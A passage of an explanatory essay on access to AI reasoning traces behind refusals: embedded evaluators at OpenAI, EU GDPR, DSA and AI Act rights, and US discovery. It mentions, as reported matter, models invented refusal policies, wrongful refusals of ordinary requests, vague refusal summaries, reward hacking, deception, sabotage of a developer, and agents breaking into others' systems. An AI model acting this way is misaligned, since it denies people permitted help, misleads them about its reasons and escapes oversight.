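| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to traces most explicitly. From early December, Transluce staff can read raw chains of thought while they review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). They can ask OpenAI for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It can take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

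Apollo's team of six will assess, among other things, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its developer. This is close to the question of faithfulness, although it concerns sabotage. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

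Anthropic has therefore carried out much of its pledge, at least with one evaluator. OpenAI has begun, but on narrower terms than Altman promised. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought the assessors were well chosen, but judged that the programme didn't meet Altman's commitment.

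OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which appears to be a repost of a CNBC story. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Either way, an employee who finds a troubling trace might now hesitate to mention it to an outsider.

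None of the announced OpenAI assessments is about wrongful refusals. Transluce could still find some, because deception and refusal can overlap. When OpenAI searched for deception in o1-preview, it found refusals based on policies the model had invented. Transluce may also run some of its own tests on the available models, so it could include a request like the leaflet writer's and read the resulting traces.

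### Auditors and regulators

A regulator can demand access that evaluators get only by invitation. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including the large language models discussed here. Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information from a developer. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A developer that fails to provide this access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

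These articles don't mention traces, but an interface that returned them would seem to count as a technical means of access, so the Commission could probably obtain raw traces from a model it was testing. The Commission would find it harder to justify demanding one customer's past conversation, since a single mistaken refusal is unlikely to amount to a systemic risk or to prove that the developer broke the Act. Article 89 lets businesses that build systems on a model complain about its developer, so the school might be able to complain, but the leaflet writer couldn't.

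American states are turning to auditors, and Illinois has scheduled annual audits from 2028. An auditor could check how a developer handles disputed refusals and, if the terms of the audit allowed it, read a sample of traces. The leaflet writer might wait a year for the findings, and they might not mention her case. California's registry of auditors could help people find a qualified one, but registration doesn't by itself entitle an auditor to read traces.

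Investigations of particular companies may reach further. Tom's Guide reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI laboratories. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what its attorney general called a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He counted the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents. Officials in such cases may seek traces as evidence, but most likely those of agents that broke into other people's systems. The White House accord of September 2026, which OpenAI cites as a reason for its assessments, commits companies to using independent auditors but is voluntary.

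### The privacy cost

The trace behind a real refusal usually repeats some of what the user wrote and may add guesses about the user or other people. If someone asks about painkillers, the trace may include speculation that the user is pregnant, underage or planning self-harm. If someone asks for help with a letter about a neighbour, it may contain a theory about the neighbour's mental health. The people described in these traces would not want a visiting researcher to read them. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack avoided this problem almost entirely because its transcripts came from tests rather than from people's conversations.

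This is a strong reason to keep evaluators from browsing customers' traces, so it makes sense that METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data. It is a weaker reason to refuse to open a trace when the user herself asks. The leaflet writer's trace contains nothing more personal than her question, and she could consent to a reviewer reading it.

Even if she consented, she would be releasing a text she has never seen, including any guesses about her, and she couldn't consent for a neighbour or for the deployer whose instructions the model had quoted. A reviewer could reduce the risk by reading the trace on the developer's premises and reporting only the reason for the refusal. The Hugging Face investigators similarly protected OpenAI's trade secrets by paraphrasing passages they couldn't quote. For a random audit, where nobody has complained and so nobody has consented, the reviewer could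 use requests written for the audit or remove identifying details first.

Deleting traces is the surest protection, but it makes a later review impossible unless the deployer kept the encrypted copy. This is probably a good tradeoff for a hospital's patients, because few would want OpenAI to store their conversations for years in case one of them might want to dispute a refusal.

### Where the leaflet writer could take her complaint

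If the school uses a hosted model, she would start with the school. Its programmer could find the conversation and the encrypted trace, reword the question and probably get her the list of cleaners. She would have her leaflet but still wouldn't know why the model had refused. The programmer could send her complaint to the developer with the conversation and the encrypted trace attached.

An employee of the developer could then open the trace, notice that she had stated her purpose, and tell her so. This is the simplest way to reopen the refusal, but it works only if the developer has a procedure for such complaints and the trace, or a key to the encrypted copy, still exists. An employee with neither the trace nor the key could rerun the request.

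She could also write to an evaluator. METR chooses its own priorities and probably wouldn't investigate one unhelpful answer about household chemicals. It might investigate a few hundred similar complaints, particularly if they suggested that a model routinely ignored what people told it. Transluce could try her question on a released OpenAI model and report how often the trace contained the same mistake, subject to OpenAI's redactions. She could show the developer the results, but Transluce couldn't make the developer reconsider.

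The Commission could put more pressure on the developer, but it would be examining compliance with the Act, and its duty to protect trade secrets might prevent it from telling her what it had read. None of these readers owes her an explanation under the terms of their access, so she would need a legal right of her own to insist on one.

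## What the law gives a refused user

A legal right to reasons usually depends on how much the decision matters. Most chatbot refusals matter little in law, because the user loses only an answer that she can look for elsewhere. A person can lose far more when a system that handles credit, benefits or care refuses a request, or when an account she needs for work is closed.

The leaflet refusal is minor. For a serious one, suppose the same woman applies online to a bank for a €2,000 loan. The bank lends only for a stated purpose, and it lets a reasoning model decide small applications without any employee checking them. Her application begins, "I need this to replace a broken boiler." The model makes the same mistake as before. It writes in its trace that she hasn't stated a purpose and declines the loan, which leaves her without heating. The summary she receives mentions a check against "lending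 guidelines".

### The threshold in European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects or "similarly significantly" affect them. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

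The leaflet refusal is fully automated, but its effect is hardly significant. The model also assessed a question, whereas the GDPR's preamble describes decisions that evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. The loan refusal fits easily, because the preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each of the model's decisions. A 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA makes that harder. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the ruling, a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. By the same logic, Article 22 would probably still apply to the loan refusal if an employee routinely clicked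 "approve".

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what meaningful information requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had. It had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this information was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score.

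The agency told CK nothing further. When she tried to enforce the judgment, the Vienna city council decided that the agency had already met its obligations. She took the council to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought the agency had to disclose the data it had used about her, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

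The Vienna court had also noticed that the information CK received showed very good credit standing, while the actual profile rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An explanation that contradicted the real assessment would be useless to her, so the court asked the Court of Justice whether she was entitled to check its accuracy. It also asked what should happen when the information needed was a trade secret.

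The Court of Justice held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it had produced its result. However complex the system was, the agency had to describe concisely and clearly the procedure and principles it had "actually applied", and show which of her personal data it had used. The Court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

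But the Court did not require the agency to disclose everything, and held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough as an explanation. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept an account of how much the result would have changed with different personal data. If the actual profile differed from the information CK had received, the agency also had to explain the difference.

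### Whether a summary would be enough

The bank's summary would fail this test because "lending guidelines" doesn't identify what the model concluded about the applicant or how that led to the refusal. A specific summary would also fail if it gave the wrong ground, because the explanation has to describe what the bank's system actually did.

The raw trace might not satisfy the Court either. Her trace is short enough to understand, but a twenty-page trace would be much like the detailed list of steps that the Court rejected. "We declined because the application did not state what the loan was for" would probably be enough if it were true, and she could answer it immediately. The bank could also resubmit her application with the purpose repeated and tell her whether the result changed, which would be close to the explanation the Court suggested.

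The leaflet writer may also be able to get parts of the trace itself. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation processes about them, even if it has made no significant decision about them. In CK's case, the Court held that this right covered the credit profile the agency had created as well as the facts it had collected. If a model writes in its trace that a user is probably pregnant, that guess resembles the profile. The same could be true of the line stating that the leaflet writer hadn't given a purpose, if the records identified her.

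On this argument, even the leaflet writer could ask for the lines about herself, but not for the general reasoning about chemicals. The GDPR also gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, so she could object that the line was false, but a correction wouldn't oblige anyone to answer her original question. The developer might object that the lines would reveal trade secrets, and it couldn't provide them if it had already deleted the trace. The argument rests on a ruling about credit profiles, so a court could well decide that a passing remark in a trace is different.

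These requests go to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. That would normally be the bank for the loan and the school for the leaflet. Both hold only an encrypted copy of the trace, so they would need the developer's help to find the relevant line.

### Review under seal

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would compromise a company's trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court held that EU law did not allow this blanket exclusion. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets, or personal data about other people, must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

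The same procedure could let someone check the bank's reasons without publishing the trace:

1. The applicant asks the bank why it refused the loan, and the bank repeats the reason in the summary.
2. She disputes the reason before the authority or a court. The bank and the developer reply that the trace is confidential.
3. The reviewer obtains the trace. If the bank has only an encrypted copy, the authority can turn to the developer, because the GDPR also lets it demand information from a processor, a company that handles data on the controller's behalf.
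4. The reviewer reads the trace in private and compares it with the stated ground. If it is unclear whether the trace shows the real cause, the reviewer asks the bank to rerun the application.
5. The reviewer tells the applicant whether the stated ground was the true one. If the balance of interests permits, she also receives the sentence that decided her case.

This extends the ruling by analogy, because the Court considered a credit assessment, not reasoning traces. The last step also goes further than the judgment, which did not require the authority to report whether the company had told the truth. The Vienna court had asked whether an authority could check the accuracy of a company's information in private, but the Court of Justice's answer dealt only with how much the person should see. Still, a reviewer with both texts would have little reason to keep quiet about a contradiction, because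 the explanation must describe what the company actually did.

The bank could argue that it need not give the reviewer the trace. The duty to hand over secrets covers only information the person would otherwise be entitled to receive, and the Court did not think people were entitled to a record of every step. A bank that gave a clear, one-sentence reason could therefore claim to have met its duty. The applicant would need some evidence that the reason was wrong, as CK had when she received a good score and a refusal. If the bank said the applicant had stated no purpose, the opening line of her application would be strong evidence against it. If the bank gave a plausible reason that had played no part in the refusal, she might have no evidence, and would depend on the authority being willing to use its own investigative powers.

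Developers would risk less from a sealed review than from showing traces to users. The staff of a data protection authority have a duty of professional secrecy, so a competitor could not train a model on what they read. An occasional private reading would also put little pressure on a developer to make its traces presentable. In court, the applicant might have a representative in the room. The EU's rules for trade secret cases, which the Vienna court considered as a possible model, let judges restrict a document to a small group that must include at least one person from each side and each side's lawyers.

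### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online intermediaries. Article 17 covers hosting services, which store material that users provide. A hosting service must give a user a statement of reasons when it removes or restricts the user's material, or suspends the user's account, because the material is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement must be clear and specific, and must include the facts and the rule behind the decision, so a bare mention of "safety guidelines" would not be enough.

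Online platforms, the hosting services that also distribute users' material to the public, have further obligations. Article 20 requires them to handle complaints, and Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified independent body. *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act*, from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, describes these bodies handling disputes over matters such as removed content, lost advertising income and suspended accounts.

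It is unclear how much of this covers ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated it as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot with that status (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The designation brings extra obligations from January 2027, including risk assessments and independent audits, but these concern risks to society and don't entitle individuals to reasons.

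Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because its chat function doesn't necessarily search the web. They leave open whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately. They also expect the designation to help outside researchers, who can apply for data to study systemic risks, including risks to public health. A researcher might use this access to study whether ChatGPT often refuses ordinary safety questions, although the results would come too late to help a user who had already been refused.

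For an individual, the important question is whether ChatGPT is a hosting service. The DSA doesn't make clear whether search engines are hosting services, and scholars disagree. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that search engines are hosting services because they store users' queries, and that ChatGPT is one too. They also see elements of an online platform in custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users can build for particular purposes. If they are right, a user could demand a statement of reasons when OpenAI closes their ChatGPT account. If OpenAI removes a custom GPT, its creator might also be able to use the complaint and dispute procedures.

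A refused question fits Article 17 badly even on their view. When the model declines to list the cleaners, it withholds an answer but doesn't remove or hide anything the leaflet writer provided. Her lawyer could call the refusal a partial suspension of the service, but that would be a weak argument when only one question went unanswered. She was also using the school's website, so ChatGPT's status would not settle her case.

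The available procedures reflect these limits. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* offers a form for reporting illegal content and mentions appeals against moderation decisions, but it describes no procedure for disputing a refused request. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) lists Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but not ChatGPT, as services whose disputes this certified body handles. Under Google's *European Union Digital Services Act Resolution Options*, the dispute route covers only certain restrictions on content and accounts, and only on services that count as online platforms.

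### The AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a right to explanation. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, if a high-risk AI system played a role in a decision about someone, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, that person is entitled to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The deployer must give the explanation, using information that the developer supplies with the system.

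The high-risk fields include employment, education and access to essential services. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are also high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. The bank's model would therefore probably qualify, but a school website that answers questions about cleaning products would not.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the EU AI Act can apply to decisions that are not fully automated. If a bank employee genuinely considered the model's advice before refusing a loan, the applicant could still ask what part the model had played. A useful answer would be that the model recommended a refusal because it found no stated purpose, but the bank could say this only if it had learned the reason from the summary or the developer.

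The date from which the right applies is harder to work out. The Act was due to apply in full to systems like the bank's from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems in these fields (Council of the European Union, 2026). Article 86 is not in those sections, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the provisions that were not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, the applicant could therefore use Article 86 now.

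Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, the bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk and that Article 86 therefore applies to none.

The treatment of older systems supports the bank. If a high-risk system is already on the market before the postponed rules take effect, the Act covers its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the right to an explanation already applied, the bank's customers would lose it in December 2027 and regain it when the bank redesigned the system, which would be strange. The later date therefore seems more likely, although a court could disagree. Until then, the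 applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR.

### The United States

Private companies in the United States have no general duty to explain their decisions. The rules that hold public agencies to their stated grounds don't apply to them, so a developer can normally refuse a request without saying why. Congress has required reasons in particular fields, such as credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a rejected applicant is entitled to the specific reasons for the decision, and the Act's implementing regulation does not accept a general reference to the lender's internal policies.

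An American applicant could therefore reject "lending guidelines" as an explanation. If the bank refused her because she had stated no purpose, it would have to tell her so, and she could reply that she had mentioned the boiler. But this right would not let her see the trace. If she suspected the reason was a pretext, she would probably have to sue.

A lawsuit would give her access to discovery, the stage at which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. Her legal claim would first have to survive an early attempt to dismiss the case. She would then have to show that the trace was relevant and that her request was proportionate to what was at stake. If the bank had only the encrypted copy, she could ask for a subpoena against the developer, even though it was not a party to the case.

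The general rules of discovery cover stored text, and a trace would not be exempt just because a model wrote it. The developer could ask the judge to let only the lawyers and their experts read the trace. This would resemble the European review under seal, except that the applicant's own lawyer would also read it. The lawyer could notice that the model had overlooked the boiler and question the bank's staff about it, whereas a European applicant who complained to the authority might receive only the authority's conclusion.

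Discovery also costs much more than a complaint to a data protection authority, and few people would hire a lawyer over a €2,000 loan. Discovery could also come too late, because a company generally has to preserve evidence only once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and by then the bank's encrypted copy might be the only one left.

The leaflet writer would not reach discovery, because an unanswered question about household cleaners gives her no grounds to sue. In the United States, she would depend on the goodwill of the school and the developer. She would depend on it almost as much in Europe, but there she could at least ask for a copy of whatever the trace contained about her.
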